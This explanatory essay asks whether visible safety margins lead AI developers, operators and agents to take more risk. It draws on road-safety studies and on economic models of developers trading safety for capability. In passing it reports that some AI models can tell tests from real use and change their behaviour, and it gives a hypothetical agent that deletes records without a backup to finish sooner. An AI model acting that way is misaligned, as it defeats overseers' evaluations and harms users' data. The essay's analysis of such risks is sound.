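# Does a visible safety margin lead AI agents, operators and laboratories to take more risk?

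## What a safety margin is and how spare margin could change behaviour

A safety margin is the distance between how a system operates and the point at which harm becomes unacceptably likely. Suppose a company spends two months testing a new AI model. Testers cannot get it to give useful help with a biological weapon, and it does not deceive them or touch files it has no permission to touch, so the company releases it. Three months later, the same testers have to assess an updated version with fewer staff than they would like. They must decide whether to check the update as closely as the original, and whether customers may now let the model work for hours without anyone approving its actions.

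European rules leave part of the decision about how much to check to the testers' judgement. Developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* of that code requires a full risk assessment before release, lighter tests throughout the model's life and monitoring once it is on the market. It also allows developers to scale their scrutiny to the risk and to rely on earlier assessments that still fit the model. A good record can therefore legitimately lead to less checking in some places. The rules don't show whether people and AI systems that see spare margin tend to use it up, or how much is left afterwards.

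The Nuclear Energy Agency's *SMAP Technical Note* (2005), which deals with nuclear power plants, calls safety margin "a fuzzy term" and divides the margin into two parts. The first lies between the plant's actual performance and the regulator's limit, and the second lies between that limit and the point where a barrier or system fails. For example, a boiler might run at 8 bar, with a legal limit of 12 and a bursting pressure of about 20. Its owners may see the 4 bar below the limit as room to run it harder. The 8 bar above the limit exist partly because nobody knows exactly at what pressure the boiler would burst, and the note counts this allowance for uncertainty as part of the margin.

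Slack, also called headroom, is the part of a safety margin that somebody sees as unused, so the boiler's owners and its inspector may see different amounts of it.

For an AI laboratory, the safety margin is usually the distance to a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the companies' own rules, describes this threshold as the level at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Some laboratories leave a margin deliberately, as Google DeepMind (2025) does by applying safeguards before a model reaches its thresholds. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European code requires developers to put a figure on their safety margin, with an allowance for gaps in the tests and for people getting round the safeguards. No instrument measures ability the way a gauge measures pressure, so the figure will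 rest on a good deal of judgement.

### Why spare margin might not stay spare

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become, or seems, safer. In a lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund explained the hypothesis that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. The usual economic account starts from a driver who wants both to be safe and to arrive early. Better brakes make her safer at her old speed, and she may prefer to trade some of that safety for time. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) stresses that this trade is not irrational. It need not leave her worse off either, because she can drive faster than before and still run a smaller risk. The model does not determine how much safety she gives up, because that depends on her preferences.

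Risk homeostasis, a stronger and still controversial theory that Gerald Wilde put forward in 1982, holds that people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a level they accept. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* compares this to a thermostat bringing a room back to its set temperature. If the theory were right, better brakes would bring no lasting gain in safety unless drivers also came to accept less risk. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) applies the idea to safety measures in systems built from language models.

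On either theory, people react to safety that they notice. Better brakes "invite" people to drive faster but shatterproof windscreens do not, as *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* observes, because a driver feels the brakes every day and notices the windscreen only in a crash. In Vrolix's summary, Hedlund used four conditions to judge whether people will compensate for a safety measure: whether it is visible, whether it affects them, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and whether they are free to change it. The model testers meet all four. They can see the clean results, which bear directly on their work, a shorter round of tests would save weeks, and they largely choose how deeply to test. Compensation is therefore likely enough to look for, but meeting these conditions does not show that it happens.

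### Harm allowances, survival reserves and apparent margins

People call at least three different things slack, and it matters which one an actor has to spare.

A harm allowance is an amount of harm or rule-breaking that a designer permits an agent. For example, the designers of a warehouse robot might tolerate ten minor bumps per thousand trips. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, researchers call this allowance a cost limit or a safety budget. Suppose the robot earns reward for speed, tighter corners save time, and it currently causes four bumps per thousand trips. It gets no reward for staying below the limit, so further training will favour tighter corners until the bumps approach ten. The robot will still be within its limit, so if the designers would have preferred four bumps, they set the limit too high.

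A survival reserve is a resource that an agent must not exhaust if it is to keep operating, such as the capital of a trading program. Here more slack does not simply mean more risk. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, modelled an agent whose gains add to its reserve and whose losses drain it. When the reserve reaches zero the agent stops for good. Its only aim is to collect as much reward as it can in a fixed number of steps, and it knows the odds of every action. They proved three things about it:

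- With a large enough reserve, the agent takes whichever action has the highest expected reward, whatever that does to its chance of survival. The reserve it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches.
- With a small reserve and many steps to go, it tends towards caution, because running out would cost it all the later rewards.
- With a small reserve and few steps left, it can turn to gambling. It has little future to lose, and a loss larger than the reserve does not count against it.

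Extra reserve could therefore make an agent take more risk in the middle of a long job and less near the end. Someone who saw only that the agent took more risk could not tell whether it had too much reserve or too little.

An apparent margin is the margin that test results or a good record suggest, and it may exceed the real one. People who test AI models can see only the apparent margin. Vrolix describes the traffic researcher Klebelsberg's model, which separates objective safety from the safety people feel. Roads become safer when objective safety grows faster than felt safety, and more dangerous when felt safety grows faster. AI models can seem safer than they are for several reasons. A limited run without failures can miss rare ones. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid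 Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A robot that uses up its harm allowance stops, if all goes well, at a limit that somebody chose. People who use up an apparent margin may pass the real limit without noticing, and may go on believing that they have room.

### Measuring how much of a gain behaviour cancels

The offset is the share of an expected safety gain that changed behaviour cancels:

offset = 1 − (observed fall in risk ÷ fall expected with unchanged behaviour)

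Suppose a new device is expected to cut accidents from 10 a year to 6 if everyone carries on as before, but they fall only to 8. The expected fall was 4 and the observed fall is 2, so the offset is 1 − 2/4, or 50%. This is a partial offset, because changes in behaviour have cancelled half the gain but people are still safer than they were. If accidents had stayed at 10, the offset would be full, at 100%. If they had risen to 11, the observed fall would be −1 and the offset 125%, and the device would have backfired. The offset can also be negative. If accidents had fallen to 5, it would be −25%, because people took more care with the device than without it.

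Energy economists use the same scale for the rebound effect, in which people respond to more efficient heating or lighting by using more of it. The British research centre UKERC defines a rebound of 100% as the loss of all the expected savings. Traffic research has an equivalent formula. In the book chapter *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Science Serving Society, 1991), the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change engineers expected, where f is the reaction of road users. The offset is f with its sign reversed. The chapter calls f "feedback", a neutral word, because calling it "risk compensation" would assume a reason for the reaction.

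Two studies in that chapter show how widely the effects range. In an experiment on private roads, drivers waiting at a junction judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. When the drivers had a car with stronger acceleration, the extra power added 0.50 seconds of margin, and they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. They used up about three quarters of the added time margin, though the share measured in accidents could differ. The other study compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Relative to the number of people crossing, cars struck about twice as many at the painted crossings. The chapter classes the paint as a safety measure that reduced safety, and suggests that it made pedestrians feel safer while approaching drivers did not take correspondingly more care.

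A count of accidents doesn't show whether they are becoming more severe. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, gives the example of a rock climber who will eventually fall. Chalk on her hands lets her climb higher first, so she falls from a greater height. The paper applies this to AI systems that grow steadily more powerful: a safety measure may only postpone the first failure until the system can do more damage. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that failure is inevitable, because a climber with a fair chance of reaching the top is better off with the chalk.

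The offset is also only as accurate as the estimate of the expected fall. If engineers promised 4 fewer accidents from a device that could only prevent 2, the formula gives an offset of 50% even though nobody changed their behaviour. The offset cannot be calculated for a clean test, because a test that finds nothing wrong does not make the model any safer, so the expected fall is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The evidence then has to come from what people did after the test, such as how many checks they dropped.

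### Who takes the risk and who bears the loss

"More risk" means something different for each of the actors around an AI system. An agent, meaning a system that acts on its own towards a goal, takes more risk when it picks actions that are more likely to cause harm or would cause worse harm if they went wrong. For example, it might delete old records without a backup to finish sooner. A habit learned in training can be enough to cause this, even if the agent has no sense of being safe. An operator is a person who supervises the agent in use, including a user who approves its actions. Operators take more risk when they read fewer of the actions they approve or grant wider permissions. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) mentions a related concern, automation bias, in which users trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny. A laboratory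 takes more risk when it trims its tests, loosens its safeguards or releases a more dangerous model than it otherwise would have. These effects can also compound, since an agent becomes more dangerous to use when its operator stops reading the actions they approve, even if the agent's behaviour has not changed.

All of this can be reasonable. Checking takes time and money, and a model that people never trust with anything is of little use. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that people might adjust their use of a system to the degree of safety achieved, and that caution becomes more likely as the stakes of failure rise. A company that has good evidence that its model handles bookkeeping safely makes sound use of its spare margin by letting the model do more bookkeeping. The company gets more work done, though it takes on more risk than it had to.

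Whether it is sound to use spare margin depends on whether the margin is real and on who bears the loss if things go wrong. The Cato Institute makes a similar distinction in a generally pro-market text on health and safety regulation, arguing that regulators should look for cases where misinformation keeps people from weighing a risk properly or where market decisions don't account for it. A driver who speeds because she wears a seat belt may have judged her own danger correctly, but she also raises the danger to cyclists, who gain nothing from her belt. Economists call it moral hazard when someone has both the incentive and the ability to shift costs onto another party in this way. The trading program is in a similar position if its losses can exceed its capital, since its owner may have to pay the rest.

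Even a real margin can support only a limited number of decisions. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2007) reported experts' concern that changes such as raising a plant's power or extending its life can challenge the original safety margins while the plant still meets every requirement, and that their combined effect can exceed the sum of their separate effects. Something similar could happen at the company with the new model if the testers drop a round of checks, the product group allows longer unsupervised runs, and the managers open the model to more customers, all because of the same clean results.

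## Do people take more risk when an activity is made safer?

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from road safety, because governments have changed cars, laws and road surfaces many times and counted the deaths before and after. People often offset part of a safety gain by taking more risk, but how much they offset varies widely between measures.

### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

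In the mid to late 1960s the United States began requiring new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman examined whether these features had saved lives. According to Vrolix, he used accident data from 1947 to 1972. He estimated how the death rate varied with alcohol, speed, income, young drivers and other factors before the rules, then projected what the rate would have been without the rules. The actual rate was no lower than the projection. Peltzman was most confident in his finding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023).

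Peltzman's explanation was that better-protected drivers drove more aggressively. He also found that part of the harm had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents damaging only property had increased, both of which are consistent with this explanation. But he inferred the change in driving from accident statistics, without observing drivers directly. In a companion study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he claimed more modestly that there was some increase in risk-taking.

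Peltzman's result also depends on his model's projected death rate. If that projection was too low, the rules would look useless even if they had worked. A reanalysis of his data found numerous errors, and the model failed to predict death rates from before the rules. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited other researchers' findings that belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham later ran a similar analysis with data up to 1981, adding car weight, the share of trucks and road type. Vrolix reports that they found signs of offsetting behaviour in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but the effect was far too small to cancel out the lives saved inside cars.

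### Wilde's feedback loop and its critics

Peltzman's model leaves the size of the offset open, but Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis predicts an offset of roughly 100% in the long run. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, held that the accident rate ultimately depends on one thing, the level of risk that a population is willing to accept. He called this the target level. His account in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) describes a loop:

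1. Drivers perceive a certain risk of an accident.
2. They compare it with their target.
3. If the perceived risk is lower, they drive faster, drive more or pay less attention. If it is higher, they take more care.
4. Everyone's driving over a year, say, produces a number of accidents.
5. That number affects how risky driving seems to the survivors, usually after a delay, and the loop begins again.

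The target is set outside the loop by four factors, which are the expected benefits and the expected costs of both risky and safe behaviour. A courier who earns a fee for each delivery would have a higher target than one on an hourly wage, and a bonus for a year without accidents would lower both couriers' targets. Better brakes change none of the four factors. Drivers may misjudge the new brakes at first, so the accident rate may rise or fall for a while, but the loop should then return it to its earlier level. Wilde therefore preferred to reward people for avoiding accidents. He cited McAfee and Winn's review of workplace programmes, in which every study found that incentives or feedback improved safety, at least in the short term. The review is good evidence for incentives, but it doesn't distinguish his theory from any other in which people respond to rewards.

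In *Risk*, the geographer John Adams proposed that everyone has a "risk thermostat" and will offset safety measures that do not change its setting, for example by driving faster once a bend in the road has been removed. He added that past experience shapes how people see costs and benefits, so two drivers may respond to the same road differently.

Wilde's favourite evidence was Sweden's switch in 1967 from driving on the left to driving on the right, which seemed to make driving more dangerous. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, then returned to their old level over about a year. Wilde thought drivers had overestimated the danger and taken extra care, then relaxed when they learned that the roads were safer than they had feared. This is strong evidence that people respond to perceived danger, but weaker evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk. Once everyone had got used to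 driving on the right, the roads were about as dangerous as before, so almost any theory would expect the old accident rate to come back.

A lasting fall in accidents after a measure that didn't change people's motives would count against Wilde's theory. The fall would have to be in accidents per hour on the road or per head of population, because his claim is about those rates. He accepted that accidents per kilometre had fallen greatly during the twentieth century. This is consistent with his theory, because if a better road lets people drive twice as fast at the same hourly risk, the risk per kilometre halves.

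The traffic researcher Leonard Evans argued that measuring risk per hour of driving could not rescue Wilde's theory. American road deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, so the risk of death per hour would have stayed the same only if drivers in 1988 averaged more than ten times the speed of drivers in 1921. Deaths per mile also differed about ninefold between some rural roads and urban motorways. Deaths per head no longer support the theory either, since they fell by more than half in the United States between the 1960s and 2012. In a 1998 rebuttal, O'Neill and Williams gave the theory about as much credence as the flat-earth hypothesis, a comparison Evans had already made.

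*Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, sets out both sides of the debate. Wilde's side raises the possibility that accidents migrate, so that making one junction safer leads to more accidents at another. A study of a single junction would then exaggerate the gain in safety. Migration cannot explain a fall in deaths across a whole country, but the theory's defenders can say that people's target level of risk has fallen, or that people persistently misjudge the risk, which Wilde's model allows as a cause of a lasting gap between actual and target risk.

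To rule these out, somebody would have to measure the target independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and nobody has found an accepted way to do so. In Vrolix's summary, the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik objected that Wilde explained neither how people set their targets nor how to measure them. One could infer the target from the accident rate, but Evans pointed out that the theory would then amount only to the claim that accident rates are related to accident rates.

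An experiment can partly avoid this problem by changing the motives that, in Wilde's theory, set people's target level of risk. In one driving-simulator study, 13 men and 11 women each drove four ten-minute sessions. The experimenters fined them for exceeding a speed limit, which was high in some sessions and low in others, and charged them either 50 cents or two dollars for each crash. With the higher limit, people drove faster but did not crash more often. With the higher charge, they crashed much less at about the same speed. Both results fit Wilde's theory, and the first is hard to explain if speed alone determines danger. However, a crash that costs two dollars is a poor model of one that might kill, and ten minutes is a short time for accident rates to affect behaviour. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, also reported support from a simulator, where drivers overcompensated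 on particular behaviours, but this does not establish that their overall risk returned to its previous level.

*People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a 2023 study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, tested for risk compensation by checking whether people stand closer to somebody in a mask. This test does not require knowing what level of risk people are trying to keep, so it separates compensation more cleanly from the idea that people have a target level of risk. The study found that people did stand closer, but that the compensation was at best partial. Most of the useful evidence concerns compensation in this sense, and does not depend on people having such a target.

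### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer and usually stops sooner on a slippery road. They did very well on test tracks, and the German researcher Langwieder predicted from past crashes that fitting them to every car in Germany would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes. Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* calls such forecasts a prime example of predictions that failed because drivers adapted. In the early trials, experimenters chose the speed from which test drivers braked, but drivers on real roads choose their own speed.

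Aschenbrenner and Biehl ran the best-known test, with a Munich taxi company. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how they randomly assigned drivers to taxis with and without the new brakes, in otherwise identical cars. Random assignment keeps the comparison from being skewed by who chooses the brakes, since cautious people may be more likely to buy safety equipment, or fast drivers better brakes. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

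Taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than taxis without them, though the difference could have been chance. Drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced somebody to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. They also had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overrating the brakes in some conditions.

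The Munich drivers therefore cancelled out the brakes' whole benefit in the number of accidents, but probably not in the harm done. Evans noted that the additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, and he classed the result as a partial offset. One taxi fleet is also a small sample for detecting a difference of 10 or 15%, so the true offset could be some way above or below 100%.

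In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed 213 taxis on the way to the airport and matched the recordings with questionnaires the drivers filled in on arrival. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 80 kilometres an hour, the difference is about 13 metres. The researchers found no difference in speed, perhaps because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their speed freely. Taxis with airbags showed no such pattern. The drivers were not randomly assigned to cars, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the drivers, but the Munich experiment points the same way.

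Accident records confirm that anti-lock brakes changed the mix of crashes more than the number. An Australian study by Delaney and Newstead, which Vrolix describes, found fewer collisions between vehicles but about 36% more cars running off the road, for no net change. Some of the offset in such figures is not due to riskier driving. Leonard Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car ahead and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. They were most likely hit from behind more often because they stopped faster than the cars following them could.

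Vaa et al. (2013) noted that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding, seems to reduce almost every type of accident except those involving pedestrians, cyclists and animals. They added that this might look like a paradox after the experience with anti-lock brakes. A plausible reason is that stability control mostly acts in emergencies, so drivers learn much less about it from ordinary trips.

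### Seat belts

A seat belt protects a driver only in a crash. Vrolix reports that belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front seats by 40 to 50%. If belts made people drive more dangerously, more pedestrians and cyclists should be hurt, because they share the extra danger without the protection. Researchers can therefore test for this effect without observing any driving.

Early studies of seat belt laws had mixed results. Britain made belts compulsory in January 1983. Harvey and Durbin estimated that deaths and serious injuries among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. They did not attribute the rises to belts alone. William Evans and John Graham compared American states between 1975 and 1987 and found that belt laws cut deaths in cars by about 8%. They also found that in states with weaker enforcement, deaths rose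 by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

Those rises would offset only about a sixth of the benefit, because far fewer people die outside cars than in them. In the 1980s and 1990s, American road crashes killed roughly 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people a year. At those totals, an 8% fall in occupant deaths would save about 2,800 people, and a 9% rise in deaths among others would kill about 450. That would still shift real harm onto people who gained nothing.

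Cohen and Einav had better data for *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. The data covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997 and included how many people in each wore belts. Cohen and Einav also addressed a problem that may have misled earlier researchers: people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts don't change how anyone drives. They therefore used the introduction of belt laws to isolate changes in belt use that did not come from drivers' own sense of danger. They found that belts clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them.

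Cohen and Einav's results also show how easily one can mistake a bad forecast for risk compensation. The government expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while their estimates implied 1,500 to 3,000. The offset formula would give a figure of about 46% to 73% for this gap, but the deaths of pedestrians and cyclists give little sign that belted drivers had become more dangerous. The forecast may have been too high, or the last people to start wearing belts may have differed from the first. However, their test would miss careless driving that endangers only people in cars.

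Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths in cars by 5 to 9%. In their main analyses, deaths outside cars did not rise. But when they gave more weight to populous states, three of four analyses linked a switch from weak to strong enforcement with more deaths outside cars, as risk compensation would predict. The evidence for little or no compensation is therefore good but not conclusive.

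Studies of individual drivers are consistent with people responding differently to added protection. Streff and Geller had volunteers drive go-karts with and without belts, and those who started without a belt drove faster once they put one on. On a 105-kilometre motorway route in the Netherlands, Janssen found that people who did not normally wear belts sped up when he made them wear one, and they continued to drive faster and closer to other cars afterwards. But when Newfoundland introduced a belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77% and drivers took no more risks than those in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, and they drove more slowly on expressways.

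### Helmets, racing cars and roofs

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, then gave them laboratory tests unrelated to cycling. The helmet wearers took more risks and scored higher on a measure of sensation seeking, even though the helmet could not protect them from anything in the tests and they had been told only that it held the eye tracker. If the effect is real, visible protection might make people bolder in general, without their weighing the danger.

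Studies of actual cyclists give little support to the idea that helmets lead to riskier riding. In a 2019 systematic review of 23 studies, Esmaeilikia and colleagues found that 18 offered no evidence of a link between helmets and riskier behaviour. Three were mixed, and the two that supported the idea came from the same laboratory. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* summarises similar findings: one study found no effect of helmets on speed, another found that men but not women rode faster with a helmet, and a meta-analysis found that helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of any harm.

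Racing drivers have much more to gain from speed than ordinary drivers. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer, and Pope and Tollison (2010) also reported evidence of risk compensation in NASCAR. These drivers are professionals who chose a dangerous job and compete for large prizes, so they are a good group in which to look for risk compensation, but their behavior doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

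On building sites, safety equipment can also let people finish a job sooner. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) asked construction workers to lay shingles on a real roof with a 27-degree slope, while a virtual scene made it seem 20 feet off the ground. They monitored the workers' movements and physical reactions under three levels of protection, and concluded that such measures "can promote a false sense of security and increase risky behavior". But they also described cases in which people who adopted one safe habit went on to adopt others.

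### When people compensate

Hedlund's four conditions for compensation explain much of this variation.

- **Notice.** Few drivers know whether their car doors contain reinforcing beams. Evans found no case in which a change that road users could not see produced a measurable response.
- **Effect.** A measure can affect people by changing the task itself, their comfort or their sense of danger. Brakes change the task at every junction, whereas a belt gives drivers little feedback.
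- **Motive.** A taxi driver can turn better brakes into more fares. Someone out for a Sunday drive gains little by arriving four minutes earlier.
- **Freedom.** Drivers can largely choose their speed because the police enforce most traffic laws loosely. A train driver whose train automatically keeps to the limit has much less room to use up a better brake.

The conditions are more useful for ranking measures than for predicting a percentage. They correctly rank anti-lock brakes above airbags and belts. According to Elvik's list of factors, which Vrolix sets out, people are also more likely to compensate if they were already being careful about the hazard that a measure removes. Drivers slow down on narrow roads, so they can speed up when the road gets wider. In New South Wales, cars went 3.2 kilometres an hour faster for every extra 30 centimetres of lane width. A Finnish study put reflector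 posts along 548 kilometres of randomly chosen road and compared them with 586 kilometres without posts. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and there was no sign that accidents fell.

If the same conditions hold for people who work with AI, they are most likely to erode the safety margins they notice in their daily work. An operator who skips a check and saves ten minutes sees the benefit immediately. There is less reason to expect people to take more risks because of a safeguard that would matter only after a serious failure, which is more like a seat belt or a reinforced door.

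### How large the offset usually is

Across the settings studied, changes in behaviour generally cancel less than half of the expected safety gain. This share, the offset, is a rough average over very different measures, and few studies were designed to measure it precisely. Evans judged that the offset for seat-belt laws was between about −20% and 10%, where a negative value means that drivers may have become slightly more careful. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than other drivers but still kept a larger margin against skidding, so their extra speed used up only part of the gain. In Munich, the offset for anti-lock brakes was close to 100% when measured by number of accidents, and for the painted pedestrian crossings described earlier it was above 100%.

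Extra risk-taking can therefore cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure. This seems most likely when the measure makes a task easier to do quickly and people notice this every day. It is not typical, however, and the evidence does not support the idea that safety measures are useless because people always return to their old level of risk.

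## Why a developer may answer better safety with more dangerous systems

Just as a driver with better brakes can drive faster, an AI developer with better safety techniques can release a more capable system, or release one more widely, without running more risk than it already accepted. Nobody has counted accidents before and after safety improvements in AI, as researchers have for cars, so most work on this question is economic theory. Theory cannot establish how much of the safety gain is cancelled by this extra risk-taking, but it identifies conditions under which safety work would help, achieve nothing or make a catastrophe more likely.

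### One developer without rivals

Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, set out a model with a single developer. People outside the company first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses how capable a system to release, C. The system either causes a catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is

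P = e^(−C/S)

Capability lowers this probability and safety work raises it. Only the ratio matters, so doubling both leaves the danger unchanged.

The developer gets nothing if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there is not. C therefore measures what capability is worth to the developer, not how well the system scores on tests, and C = 0 stands for the most capable system that carries no risk. The constant k is the value of life without the risky system, compared with a catastrophe. The developer picks C to make P(C + k) as large as possible:

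1. A little more capability raises C + k but lowers P. The net effect is the derivative, e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S].
2. At the best choice the derivative is zero, so C + k = S, and therefore C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the developer does best with C = 0.
3. Putting this choice back into the survival formula gives P = e^(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is zero, the probability of survival is 1/e, or about 37%, however much safety work people do, because the developer adds just enough capability to cancel the benefit (an offset of 100%). If k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so more safety work makes survival less likely. Safety work makes survival more likely only if k is negative, which would mean the developer thinks life without the system is worse than a catastrophe. Trammell considers a positive k the most plausible case.

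One more unit of capability raises the developer's payoff by the proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers survival by the proportion 1/S. At the developer's best choice these are equal, so C + k = S. If S doubles from 2 to 4, C + k also doubles from 2 to 4. With k = 1, capability triples from 1 to 3 while safety work only doubles, so the system becomes more dangerous. Someone with a good life to lose starts out very cautious, and so can become much less cautious as safety improves.

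Trammell compares safety work to a subsidy on carrots. When carrots get cheaper, a shopper will probably buy more of them, but she may buy more potatoes, fewer or the same number. Similarly, when safety work makes capability less risky, a developer will probably choose more capability, but the chance of survival may rise, fall or stay the same.

### Why a ceiling on capability matters

Developers cannot add valuable capability without limit. At any given time the technology goes only so far, and further gains cost more than they bring in. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on C. With a ceiling of 3 and k = 1, the model gives these results:

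| Safety work, S | Capability chosen, C | Probability of survival, P | Value to the developer, P(C + k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.74 | 2.96 |

As safety work increases, survival first falls and then rises. With little safety work, a risky system is not worth releasing. With more, it becomes worth releasing, and the developer adds capability faster than the safety work can offset the added risk. Capability reaches its ceiling at S = 4, after which all further safety work improves survival. Survival climbs back to 0.61 only at S = 6, and reaches 0.90 only at about S = 28.

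Between S = 2 and S = 4, the offset is nearly 180%. The probability of catastrophe would have fallen from 39% to 22% if the developer had kept C at 1, but it rises to 53% instead. Between S = 4 and S = 10, the same developer offsets none of the safety improvement.

The last column shows that the developer gains at every step, even as a catastrophe becomes more likely, so the developer is not making a mistake by its own standards. Other people would share the catastrophe, so whether they gain depends on how much of the benefit reaches them.

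Aviation probably followed a similar curve. Trammell observes that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes in total. Safer aeroplanes made mass air travel possible. Further safety work then greatly lowered the probability of a crash per flight, because passengers have little to gain from more reckless flying. Racing drivers usually still have much to gain from taking more risk, which may be why compensation for safety measures seems stronger in NASCAR than on ordinary roads.

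The sudden change at S = 4 comes from treating the ceiling as a hard limit. Trammell expects that in reality developers would always compensate at least slightly. But the full offset at k = 0 does not depend on the exact survival formula. With P = 1 − C²/S, for example, the developer keeps the probability of survival at two thirds for any S.

Both formulas assume that safety work protects very capable systems at least as well as modest ones. A filter that catches dangerous requests to a simple chatbot but fails on a more capable agent would give the developer a reason to stay with the chatbot. Safety work done after the developer has committed to a system reduces risk without leading it to choose a more dangerous one, at least until it plans its next release.

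### When the developer misjudges how safe it is

Overconfidence does the most harm when an accurate view of the danger would have led a developer to show restraint. A developer that believes people have done twice as much safety work as they really have will choose C = 2S − k. In the example above, at S = 1 it would release a system with C = 1 instead of holding back, and the chance of survival would fall from 100% to 37%. At S = 2 it would choose the ceiling, and the chance of survival would be 22% instead of 61%. At S = 4 and S = 10 the mistake would make no difference, because a developer with the right figures would also choose the ceiling.

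A constant exaggeration of this kind lowers survival, but in Trammell's model without a ceiling it does not change whether more safety work helps or hurts. Misjudging an improvement matters more. A developer that mistakes a doubling of safety work for a quadrupling will add more capability than the real improvement justifies, while one that underestimates the improvement will compensate less.

One reader of the post doubted that developers and safety researchers want very different things, and thought they mostly disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell agreed that this disagreement could be the bigger reason they value safety work differently.

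### Competition between developers

A developer with rivals also has to worry that one of them will be first to use the new safety technique to build more capable systems. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) begins with a puzzle in which researchers discover how to make many AI systems act according to human values with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. A few years later, the systems that companies release are still as risky as before.

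In their model, a curve shows the best performance each company can reach at each level of safety. The discovery raises the curve, so a company can get the same performance from a safer system. But it can instead choose a riskier system that performs better, and it has good reason to if the best performer is likely to win the market. When every company does this, the whole safety gain can disappear.

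The performance boundary is the level at which further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. It works like Trammell's ceiling. Companies at the boundary cannot turn extra safety into performance, so any safety improvement reduces risk. Companies that care little about safety are likely to be there already, so Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app, suggests that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious. If companies are fairly careful, small improvements may not reduce risk until they have raised performance to the boundary. An improvement that also helps researchers move the boundary outwards would bring back some risk compensation.

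Total risk can rise in this model, but Modeling Cooperation calls that "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It happens only if the safety improvement works at all levels of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Trammell's model has no race, so it needs no such formula, but it rests on a similar assumption about how well safety work carries over to more capable systems. There is therefore a stronger case for expecting developers to offset some of a safety improvement than for expecting the improvement to raise total risk.

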